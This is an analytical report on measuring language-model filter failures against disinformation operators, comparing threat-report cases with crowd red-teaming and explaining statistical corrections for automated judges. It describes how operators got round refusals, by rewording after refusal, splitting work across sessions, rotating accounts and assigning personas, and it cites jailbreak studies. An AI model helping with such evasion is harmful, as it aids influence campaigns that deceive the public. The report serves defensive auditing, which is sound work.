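The operator usually supplies the message and leaves the wording to the model. In Kenya, one person gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags and received batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used an identical template to advertise retail brands. The French agency had Claude rewrite genuine news stories with a different political slant for each country. Its network of about 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

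Disinformation operators do not always need text that contains a falsehood. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned generated comments blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills, and posted them on X beside links to legitimate news stories. Americans sincerely argue about this issue, but these operators were only posing as Americans. A success criterion that requires a false statement would score many of those comments as harmless.

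| Task | Example from the threat reports | How the request looks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and rewriting | Recasting a news story for another country and political slant | Usually ordinary |
| Translation | Turning Russian articles about a court case into Argentinian Spanish | Ordinary |
| Comments in bulk | Fifty tweets of a set length on electricity prices | Much like advertising |
| Personas | Telling the model that it is now a particular activist, then chatting with his contacts | Harmful if the request shows that he is real |
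| Planning | A six-part plan to discredit a Japanese politician | Harmful |
| Administration | Staff contracts, status reports, spreadsheets of account names | Mostly ordinary |

The companies describe the prompts but publish few of them, so outsiders can roughly count cases but cannot calculate what share of prompts look harmful. Going by the companies' descriptions, the operator in at least twelve of the fifteen cases made at least one request whose wording revealed fabrication, impersonation, harassment or hidden coordination. Such requests were probably a minority of what each operator sent. In the operation OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, only a small proportion of the activity concerned coordination, and most of the rest was articles and comments.

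The failure rate depends heavily on how much context the labeller has. In a made-up example, an operator sends 100 requests, ten of them openly harmful and 90 ordinary ones that serve the same campaign. The filter stops eight of the ten and none of the 90. A labeller who judges each text alone counts two failures, while one who knows about the campaign and counts everything written for it finds 92. An auditor has to choose between these two definitions of failure before comparing operators with crowd red-teamers.

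OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on threat actors' patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions with a model. An audit that tests only single messages leaves out account-level enforcement, which may be the only layer that can recognise the 90 ordinary requests as part of a campaign.

### Where crowd prompts mislead

The table below lists the main differences between operators and crowds and shows whether each would make a failure rate based on crowd prompts too high or too low.

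| What differs | Crowd-based rate is probably | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Too high if labellers see only the text, too low if they know the campaign | Inferred |
| Openness of intent | Too low | Inferred; a related experiment found no such effect |
| Language | Wrong in either direction | Measured with generated prompts |
| Topicality | Too low | Inferred, with some indirect measurement |
| Number of steps | Too low | Inferred; a developer's simulation agrees |
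| Volume | Right per request, too low per piece of content | Arithmetic |
| Persistence | Too low per goal | Inferred |

Crowdworkers and contest entrants try to produce failures that a judge will recognise, whereas operators need text they can post, and dull text is often enough. A contest entrant may spend an hour inventing a trick that no operator would bother with, which raises the crowd's success rate. But a filter may stop most of these tricks and still let through nearly everything an operator needs.

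Unlike crowd red-teamers, disinformation operators often have a reason to hide their purpose from the model. When Claude objected to the political weighting in a scheme for scoring journalists at a radio station in the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator kept the weighting but relabelled it in neutral terms. Operators of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. Both cases suggest that failure rates estimated from crowd data are too low, but neither includes a count of how often rewording worked.

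Some operators reveal their identity or purpose. One, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, announced an operation to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" in a file loaded into hundreds of sessions. The Iranian users hid their location from Anthropic's systems but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. The man in Bangladesh called his program "fake_news_3.py". Crowd red-teamers who openly ask for propaganda are therefore more realistic than they seem, at least as a model of the operators who get caught.

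Operators also spread the work over more steps. A crowdworker tries to get a complete harmful answer in one short conversation, while an operator can ask for the article in one session, a translation in another and supporting comments in a third. Each request will look milder than the whole. Some instructions no longer appear in the prompt. A group that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement kept lists of banned words, approved sources and account-management rules in its AI agent's permanent memory. Claude also scored lower in Anthropic's simulated influence operations than on single questions, which suggests that multi-step work is harder to stop, although the simulations also used harder tactics, which may explain some of the difference.

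Splitting a task can also give an operator part of what they wanted. When Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, a request intended to make security forces target them, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. A pass/fail score counts the original request as a failed attack, even though the campaign got a weaker version of the story.

The Bangladeshi program asked for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts in each request. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which would take 100 such requests. If the filter failed on 6% of them (an invented rate), the six failures would release 198 items, including 18 complete stories. A crowd of red-teamers might estimate the 6% correctly without showing how much material got out.

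Operators persist differently from crowd red-teamers. A paid crowdworker can abandon a topic after one refusal, and a contest entrant may keep searching for a new jailbreak, but an operator with a working template reuses it. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and detection. Reuse also makes one operator's results strongly correlated. Thousands of requests succeed while the template works, and they may all fail once the provider blocks it. The failure rate among real operators could therefore change sharply when a single large operator finds or loses a template, and averages over varied crowd prompts do not show this.

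### Local stories and other languages

The two groups differ most visibly in language. Anthropic's 2022 crowd red-teamers lived in the United States. The operators in "Trolling Stone" prompted mostly in Russian and published in Argentinian Spanish. Both Chinese groups in OpenAI's June report prompted in Simplified Chinese to get comments in English. The Iranian operations worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

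Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how language and local subject matter affect a filter in *Anecdoctoring*. They collected 9,815 fact-checking articles published between 2022 and 2024, covering English and Spanish claims in the United States and English and Hindi claims in India. Software grouped the claims by similarity into 501 clusters, each representing a broader narrative. For example, one cluster held 20 claims linking celebrity deaths to COVID-19 vaccines.

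For each cluster, GPT-4o extracted a knowledge graph, a map of the people, places and products in the claims and how the claims connect them. It then used the graph to write an attack, a set of instructions to write a false tweet that fit the narrative. The researchers regenerated attacks until an automatic judge rated them as breaking OpenAI's usage policies, and someone who knew the language and culture reviewed each one. They sent the attacks to four models and counted an attack as successful if the judge scored the output at least 4 out of 5 for harm.

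For comparison, they also generated attacks from single randomly chosen claims and from all the claims in a cluster without a graph. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four language-country pairs.

| Model | Single claim | Clustered claims | Clustered claims with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 86.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.0% | 90.9% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.0% | 70.3% | 79.2% |
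| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 26.7% | 30.6% |

On the three models where prompts succeeded most often, prompts based on a whole narrative did better than prompts based on an isolated claim. Influence campaigns usually develop narratives, while a crowdworker is more likely to try a single false claim, so crowd data may underestimate the failure rate. But isolated claims did better on the smallest Llama model, and the study had no crowd-written prompts for a direct comparison.

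Against Llama 3.1 70B, attacks with a graph succeeded 83% of the time in English for the United States but 55% in Spanish, contrary to the common expectation that filters are weakest outside English. The rates for the 8B model were 29% and 18%. Spanish attacks also succeeded less often than English ones on both Llama models in the two comparison conditions. The gap on the 70B model is too wide to attribute to chance, but the 8B model's gap for attacks with a graph is about the size of the margin of error. The GPT models showed no such gap, and in India, attacks on the 70B model succeeded more often in Hindi (93%) than in English (86%).

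The lower Spanish rate may not be due to language alone. The Spanish claims came from different fact-checkers and covered partly different stories, and the models' refusals clustered on certain subjects, especially COVID-19. A set of prompts with more health claims would draw more refusals in any language. Format mattered too. When Cuevas and colleagues made small changes to the prompts and asked for a news headline instead of a tweet, the success rate for Hindi attacks on the 8B model rose above 70%. An auditor therefore cannot correct an English crowd's failure rate with a single multiplier for each language.

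Translating the crowd's prompts would not help much. The people named most often in the Indian and American narratives did not overlap, but within each country they were largely the same in both languages. In the United States, attacks failed on some narratives about foreign wars and on potentially defamatory claims about public figures. In India, they failed on conflict between Hindus and Muslims. Two filters with the same overall failure rate could fail on quite different subjects.

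The study also tested whether phrases such as "frame it as a real event" set off the filters. Removing them did not raise the success rate on the GPT models or the larger Llama. This is some evidence against the idea that operators gain much from discreet wording. But the requests still plainly asked for a false tweet, and the GPT models already complied about nine times in ten, so their success rate had little room to rise.

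These prompts are closer to operators' interests than most crowd prompts, but operators did not write them. Fact-checkers record falsehoods that have spread, including honest mistakes, and some clusters concerned pyramids and aliens. The selection rule kept only attacks that the judge labeled policy violations, which excludes the ordinary-looking requests common in the threat reports. GPT-4o also wrote the attacks later used against it, which may have inflated their success rate, although the rates stayed fairly stable when a Llama model wrote the attacks. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current filters.

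### An earlier election benchmark

Before most of these threat reports appeared, Williams, Chan and colleagues built DisElect, a benchmark based on the workflow of a campaign, for *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024). It has 2,200 prompts for four tasks: writing a news article, creating a social media account, posting a reaction to the article and replying to the post. Half the prompts concern false voting rules in British towns, and the other half concern claims about members of parliament. The researchers filled in templates with different towns, politicians and political viewpoints, but didn't try rewording the prompts or using jailbreaks.

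Of 13 models released between 2019 and 2024, only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test. The models that refused more also refused some of the 50 harmless election questions included as a check. All three refused more often when the prompt asked for a right-wing persona than for a left-wing one, so a politically skewed crowd could get a different failure rate for the same filter.

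The low refusal rates are weaker evidence of a faulty filter than they seem. Of the 2,200 prompts, 200 only ask for the biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town. Another 250 are about an MP approving a nuclear power station, which would be unremarkable if true. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of their prompts look harmless, and they don't claim that models should refuse them. They think providers are more likely to recognise misuse from patterns than from a single request, which fits the cases the threat reports later described.

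Later results are mixed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with most of the requests in *Anecdoctoring*, while two Claude models made almost no mistakes on the single questions in Anthropic's 2026 election tests. The prompts and judges differed too much to show a trend. Meanwhile, the French agency was using Claude to write and rewrite political articles. A model could allow this and still score almost perfectly if the harmful test prompts were more openly harmful than the agency's requests, so such a score may be weak evidence of how the model responds to real operators.

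### Repeating a falsehood and writing one on request

Some audits mix disinformation operators with people who only want to know whether something is true. *How Journalistic Red-Teaming Can Help AI Companies Fix Misinformation Blindspots* (O’Connor, 2024) explains that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with three kinds of prompt. The "innocent user" prompt asks a neutral question about a false story. The "leading prompt" assumes the story is true and asks for details. The "malign actor" prompt is meant to generate misinformation and may include instructions for getting around the filter.

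Only the malign actor resembles a disinformation operator. If a chatbot repeats a false story as true to an innocent user, the cause may be a bad source or missing information, and better refusal training would not necessarily help. The same model might refuse to write propaganda about that story. A model can also correctly identify a claim as false and still write a persuasive article for it when asked.

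In 2024, NewsGuard's monthly audit gave each of ten chatbots 30 prompts based on ten false claims. O'Connor reports failure rates of 30% to 50% for leading models in these audits, and 32% in a separate test using stories from 167 Russian disinformation sites posing as local American news. These results are old and the products change quickly, but even an up-to-date combined figure could not serve as a failure rate for operators.

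As an invented example, suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of innocent prompts, 30% of leading ones and 65% of malign ones. With equal numbers of each, the combined failure rate is 35%. If the developer gives the chatbot better news sources and the innocent rate falls to 1%, the public is better informed and the combined rate drops to 32%, but an operator using malign prompts still succeeds 65% of the time.

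NewsGuard's analysts have journalistic knowledge that most crowdworkers lack, and they choose claims that are already circulating. The company also sells red-teaming and other services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that misinformation is a serious problem it can help fix. Its claim that this red-teaming can cut failures by two thirds or more therefore needs independent confirmation.

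### Operators nobody has caught

Threat reports include only detected operators, and detection depends on the same behaviour that an auditor wants to measure. Anthropic looks for signals that campaigns leave while operators are still planning and writing. An operator who runs an automated program or describes the whole scheme to the model gives investigators more to find than one who asks for an occasional translation.

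In a hypothetical population of 100 operators, 40 are conspicuous and 60 are quiet. The provider detects 20 of the conspicuous operators (50%) and 3 of the quiet ones (5%). Conspicuous operators are therefore 40% of the population but 87% of the cases it can report. If their requests are also easier to refuse, an auditor who copies the reported cases will underestimate the failure rate among all operators.

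The published cases may also overstate how successful operators are in general. Operators who give up after one refusal may leave too little evidence for an investigation, while those who get what they want stay and build up a record. Nobody can tell from these cases whether this error is larger than the opposite one.

Companies find some disinformation campaigns with outside help. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic, and a lead from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of a Russian campaign in several other African countries. Companies are therefore more likely to find campaigns that interest journalists or leave traces on large social networks.

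The companies then choose which cases to publish. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), Anthropic called the cases in an early report "representative of broader patterns", though it had also picked them for how clearly they illustrated new trends. In its 2026 report, the company says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has identified. There are also few cases. In October 2025, OpenAI put its total since February 2024 at just over 40 networks, including those for scams and hacking. An auditor can use these reports to decide which kinds of request a test must include, but should be wary of using them to set the proportion of each.

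### When operators use another model

Disinformation operators can bypass a provider's filter by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No provider can then see their requests, ban them or update the safeguards. They can also remove much of the model's refusal training.

The clearest example is the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, later Japan's prime minister. The model refused, which the usual measure counts as a success for the filter. At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online that did not appear to come from its models. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models,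 including DeepSeek and Qwen.

Cost would not keep many operators on a filtered service. Williams and colleagues estimated in 2024 that ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a commercial writing service, $0.30 through Google's Gemini API, and $9 with Llama 3 70B on a rented computer, which is $8.70 more than Gemini.

Yet operators keep using filtered services. OpenAI said it could not determine why the two Chinese groups in its June report had used an American model to criticise American AI. They may have wanted better English or found ChatGPT more convenient. Operators also combine services. The user behind the Russian campaign in Africa wrote image prompts for Google's Gemini, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.

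The effect of a better filter on the total amount of disinformation depends on how much of the blocked work operators replace elsewhere. If operators send N requests, the failure rate falls by d, and they replace a share r of the lost outputs, then

reduction in disinformation = N × d × (1 − r)

Suppose, for illustration, that operators make 10,000 requests and a filter cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%. The model then produces 1,000 fewer harmful outputs, but if operators replace 80% of the lost outputs, the public sees only 200 fewer. The threat reports show that replacement happens, but they don't estimate r, which probably varies with the task and the operator's skills.

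Replacement can also change the failure rate. If a stricter filter drives away the operators with the most openly harmful requests, a larger share of the remaining requests will look ordinary. The measured failure rate could then rise even though the filter has improved and fewer operators use the service.

The number of outputs also does not indicate how many people will see them. A Russia-linked user in OpenAI's February report generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them posted by different accounts. One had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

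## Judging outputs and correcting cheap labels with expert ones

After collecting a model's answers, an auditor has to decide which of them are disinformation. A cheaper judge can label the answers, and specialists can then label a random sample of the same answers, which lets the auditor measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. The correction brings the judge's estimate closer to the one the specialists' criterion would give, so the specialists need a clear criterion before they start labelling.

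### Deciding what to count

A labeller often needs outside information to recognise a false claim, as with the registration deadlines mentioned earlier. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe this problem from their own labelling. Someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Labellers who can't check claims will therefore tend to miss the most convincing falsehoods. They are probably least able to check local stories, which operators often use.

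Disclaimers are also difficult to judge because deleting one sentence may make a harmless text harmful. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) asked each of ten models for 120 news articles supporting false or misleading narratives, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Team members read the 840 texts from seven of the models and recorded whether the model had refused because the request was for disinformation, written the article with a disclaimer, or done neither. A note that an AI had written the text counted as a disclaimer, even without a warning that the story was false.

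Falcon was the most cautious of the seven models. The human labellers found 35 refusals and 11 disclaimers among its 120 texts. GPT-4, given the same options, found 17 refusals and 52 disclaimers. The effect of this error depends on how the auditor treats disclaimers:

| What counts as stopping the request | Share not stopped, human labels | Share not stopped, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 71% | 86% |
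| Refusals and disclaimers | 62% | 43% |

GPT-4's labels make the filter look worse than it was under the first rule and better than it was under the second. None of these figures is a true failure rate, because some of the remaining texts argued against the narrative. Across all seven models, the human labellers agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa between GPT-4 and the humans was only 0.45. The models are obsolete, but a judge today can still confuse a disclaimer with a refusal.

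Vykopal and colleagues then sorted the texts into "safe", "dangerous" and neutral. A text was safe if it argued against the narrative or if the model had refused or added a disclaimer. It was dangerous only if it was well written, looked like a news article, supported the narrative and added new arguments. These rules suit a study of what models can invent, but they are a poorer measure of what a disinformation operator could use. Operators can delete disclaimers, and they tend to supply the message. When the prompts included a summary of the story, the models supported it more strongly but added fewer new arguments, probably because they repeated those in the summary. A competent write-up of an operator's talking points could therefore count as neutral.

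Wan and colleagues distinguish between labelling whether the model did what the request asked and labelling whether the output could cause harm. Their criterion weighs the two by severity. For weapons or hacking, they counted an answer as a success for the attacker if the model agreed and gave steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the text had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction did not count. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the study's automatic judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

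An auditor should settle such cases in writing before the labelling starts. The criterion suggested earlier for the election example counts any answer that presents a false statement about voting as fact and needs no more than light editing. A fake polling notice whose last line calls it fictional would count, because deleting one line is light editing, but an article that rebuts the false date throughout would not. The labellers would need a sheet of the official dates, hours and eligibility rules.

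### Eight judges on the same answers

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-team papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the outputs.

One study tested how much the choice of judge affects results. It took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely reused collection, and attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with GCG, which appends an optimised string to each prompt. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers. By these labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. Eight automatic judges of the kinds used in the reviewed papers gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7% for the same answers.

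The table below compares the judges with the human labels, combining both models. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the 48 human-labelled successes that the judge flagged. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other 992 answers that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Missed | False alarms | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% |
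| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scores, criteria stated | 7 | 24 | 85% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria stated | 9 | 8 | 81% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 79% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 score, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 1.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% |

A judge can get the rate right while misclassifying many answers. The GPT-4o judge with the 1–5 score flagged 48 answers, as many as the human did, but the human had not flagged 16 of them. The judge's rate also depended on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 or more gave 4.6%, and counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The 0–10 judge's rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cutoff moved, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

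Several judges did badly on misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for it, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for content such as fake news or fake reviews. A judge's accuracy over all kinds of harm therefore does not reliably indicate its accuracy on disinformation.

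The choice of judge matters less when the difference being measured is large. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that removes the internal signal behind a model's refusals, and all eight judges put its success rate at least 58 percentage points above GCG's. But under GCG, where the two models differed only slightly, the HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation rated them the other way around.

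The human labels came from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference, not as the truth. The requests were all in English and the models are old, so these error rates will not carry over to another audit. An auditor has to measure the judge's error rates again on the answers being audited.

### From the flagged rate to the failure rate

Call the failure rate θ. The judge flags a share TPR of the failures, and failures make up a share θ of all outputs. It also flags a share FPR of the harmless outputs, which make up the remaining 1 − θ. The expected share of flagged outputs is therefore

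flagged rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction requires a judge that flags failures at a higher rate than harmless outputs. If the two rates are equal, the correction's denominator is zero and the flags provide no information about which outputs are failures.

In an invented example, a judge labels 10,000 outputs and flags 1,300 of them, or 13%. Experts label another 400 outputs, drawn at random from the same pool, and the judge labels these too:

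| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: failure | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Expert: harmless | 18 | 345 | 363 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

Using the expert labels alone, the estimated failure rate is 37/400, or 9.25%. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value due to chance, is √(0.0925 × 0.9075 / 400), or 1.4 percentage points. The judge's 13% has a standard error of only 0.3 points, but it estimates how often the judge labels an output a failure rather than how often failures occur.

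The judge caught 30 of the 37 failures, a TPR of 81.1%, and flagged 18 of the 363 harmless outputs, an FPR of 5.0%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is

(0.130 − 0.0496) / (0.8108 − 0.0496) = 10.6%

This removes the judge's bias, but the standard error is 1.7 points, worse than the 1.4 from the expert labels alone. The method uses the expert labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates and does not use the direct evidence that 37 of the 400 outputs were failures.

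### Starting from the expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, a method published in 2023, starts from the expert estimate and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the draw. The judge flagged 12% of the 400 outputs that the experts saw but 13% of the other 10,000. The experts' sample therefore probably contained slightly fewer failures than usual. The estimate is

θ = expert rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the expert set)

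The judge's bias cancels because it affects both flagged rates equally. Xu and Sun (2026) explain in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the original method sets λ to 1, and that setting it to 0 gives the expert-only estimate. In the example, λ = 1 gives 9.25% + 1% = 10.25%, with a standard error of 1.3 points, a small improvement on 1.4.

Setting λ to 1 assumes that one extra flagged output means one extra failure. But only 63% of the flagged outputs in the expert set were failures, as were 2% of the unflagged ones, so one extra flag means about 0.6 extra failures. The tuned version of the method, known as PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the variance. For yes/no labels, this is

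λ = (C / n) / (V / n + W / N)

where C is the covariance of the expert and judge labels, V and W are the variances of the judge's labels in the two sets, and n and N are the sizes of the expert and large sets. Here C = 0.075 − 0.0925 × 0.12 = 0.0639, V = 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056 and W = 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.1131, so λ = 0.58. The estimate is 9.25% + 0.58 × 1% = 9.8%, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

The auditor would need about 720 expert labels to get the same precision without the judge. More verdicts from this judge would add very little. Even an unlimited number would only give the 400 expert labels the precision of about 740, because the judge's flags are too loosely related to real failures. A more accurate judge would help more than additional outputs.

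With enough data, tuning prevents a bad judge from making the estimate worse, because λ falls towards 0 when the judge is bad. The benefit in practice may be smaller than in this example. Xu and Sun report that improvements from the tuned version are often small or negligible.

### Fitting everything at once

Maximum likelihood looks for the values of θ, TPR and FPR that would make the observed counts most probable. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write the probability of each result in terms of these three quantities. An expert-labelled output is a failure that the judge catches with probability θ × TPR, for example, and a false alarm with probability (1 − θ) × FPR. For the invented counts, the method maximises

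30 log(θ TPR) + 7 log(θ (1 − TPR)) + 18 log((1 − θ) FPR) + 345 log((1 − θ)(1 − FPR)) + 1,300 log(q) + 8,700 log(1 − q)

where q is the flagged rate, TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ). The maximum is at θ = 9.8%, with a TPR of 82% and an FPR of 5.4%. This agrees with tuned prediction-powered inference, and in large samples the two methods are equally precise.

Shen and colleagues' own contribution is to restrict the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. They use the expert labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for each rate, a range with a 75% probability of containing the true value under a simple prior. In the example, the intervals are about 72% to 87% for the TPR and 3.9% to 6.6% for the FPR. The unrestricted values already fall within these intervals, so the restriction has no effect here.

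If the judge had flagged 20% of the large set, unrestricted maximum likelihood would raise the false positive rate to 8.6% and put the failure rate at about 14%. The restricted version would hold both error rates at their upper limits, attribute more of the flags to real failures, and give about 16%. However, the gap between 12% and 20% is far too large to be plausibly due to chance. It more likely means that the two sets came from different populations, in which case neither estimate is reliable.

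Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The restriction reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. A stratified version, which groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each group, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. These reductions in squared error correspond to reductions of about 5% and 16% in the typical error.

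The restriction helps most when expert labels are scarce, because it keeps the judge's estimated error rates plausible. Shen and colleagues' theory covers the simpler case in which the auditor fixes the two rates in advance. If the fixed values are slightly wrong, the estimate stays biased no matter how much data the auditor collects, so the unrestricted method eventually becomes more accurate. An auditor with many expert labels can therefore use tuned prediction-powered inference and lose little accuracy. None of the tests involved disinformation, and the main simulated ones used failure rates of 40% to 60%, much higher than a developer would want before a release.

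### When failures are rare

The same judge is much less useful when the filter is good. Suppose that its TPR is 81% and its FPR 5%. If 1% of outputs are failures, the judge flags

0.81 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.8%

of them, and 86% of the flags are false alarms. If the developer then reduces the failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the flagged rate falls only to 5.1%. A dashboard that plots the judge's flags would hardly register the improvement.

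Errors in the estimated FPR are especially harmful here. An estimate that is one percentage point too low raises the Rogan–Gladen result by about 1.3 points, more than the entire failure rate of 1%. An estimate that is too high can make the result negative. Shen and colleagues show that when the auditor uses fixed values for the TPR and FPR, a small error in the TPR has θ/(1 − θ) times the effect of an equal error in the FPR, where θ is the failure rate. At a 1% failure rate, the FPR error therefore matters 99 times as much. Expert time is better spent confirming that apparently harmless outputs are harmless than measuring exactly how many failures the judge catches.

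With 400 expert labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the approximate standard errors at a 1% failure rate would be:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.5 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.5 |

Without tuning, prediction-powered inference helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes, roughly, than there are failures. In the worked example, the judge made 25 mistakes and there were 37 failures, so it helped a little. At a 1% failure rate, it would make about five mistakes for every failure, and using it without tuning would more than double the standard error. Tuning prevents this by giving the judge's verdicts very little weight. Even with unlimited verdicts, 400 expert labels would then give an estimate only about as precise as 450 expert labels would without the judge.

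These standard errors are unreliable because, at a 1% failure rate, 400 expert labels would contain about four failures, so the auditor would be estimating the TPR from four outputs. Failures this rare need other methods, which a later section covers.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Developers sometimes need to decide whether the failure rate is below an agreed limit, rather than estimate the rate itself. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction for this. Its test assumes the model is unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise, and aims to keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model at or below a chosen level, such as 5%.

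The test first converts the limit α into the flagged rate the judge would produce at that limit, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the flagged rate and in both of the judge's error rates. The model passes if the judge's actual flagged rate is below the result. In the worked example, a limit of 15% corresponds to a flagged rate of 16.4%. Subtracting a margin of 2.3 points gives 14.0%, so the model passes because its flagged rate is 13%.

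With a limit of 12.5%, the threshold is 12.3% and the model fails. Yet the expert labels alone would pass it, since by the usual approximation they need a rate below 9.8% and found 9.25%. Adding 10,000 judge verdicts has made the test weaker. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge helps in large samples:

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR) / θ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

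For the invented judge and a limit of 12.5%, the left side is 0.58 and the right side is 0.78, so the auditor should use the expert labels alone. If the judge's FPR were 1% instead of 5%, the two sides would be 0.64 and 0.41, and the judge would help.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference were usually better at passing safe models. The advantage of their own method is that the auditor can use it to work out how good a judge has to be. Every practical method did worse than a hypothetical test given the judge's exact error rates, because practical methods have to estimate those rates from a small sample.

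The theorem allows the risk of certifying an unsafe model to exceed the chosen level by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, so the protection is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee described in the paper's abstract. That amount depends partly on the number of failures the experts found, which is only 37 in the example. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, which is when a developer would most like to certify a model.

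### How the correction can go wrong

The correction fails if the experts label only the outputs that the judge flagged. Most of the failures are among those outputs, but the experts never see a failure that the judge missed or a harmless output that it correctly passed. The estimated TPR and FPR are therefore both 100%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by zero. If the auditor instead multiplies the 13% flagged rate by the 63% that the experts confirm, the result is 8.1%, which leaves out about 1.7 percentage points of failures among the outputs that the judge passed.

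Experts can still label flagged outputs at a higher rate, provided that they also label a random sample of the unflagged ones and the auditor weights each group by its true size. By the standard survey formula, the best split of the 400 labels in the example is about 137 flagged outputs and 263 unflagged ones. This split would reduce the standard error from 1.1 to 0.9 points without requiring more labels.

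The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Their figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each system would not reveal this difference, because the accuracy is the same on both.

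Wan and colleagues' data contain a real case. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3. Suppose an auditor corrected its results using the combined error rates from the table above:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Classifier, uncorrected | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Classifier, corrected with combined error rates | 6.9% | 2.4% |

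The correction makes the comparison worse by widening a gap that hardly exists in the human labels, because it averages the classifier's poor performance on one model over both. The average over the two models is still correct, at 4.6%. An auditor who wants a single overall rate can therefore tolerate uneven errors if the experts label a random sample of the whole mixture, but comparing models requires expert labels for each one.

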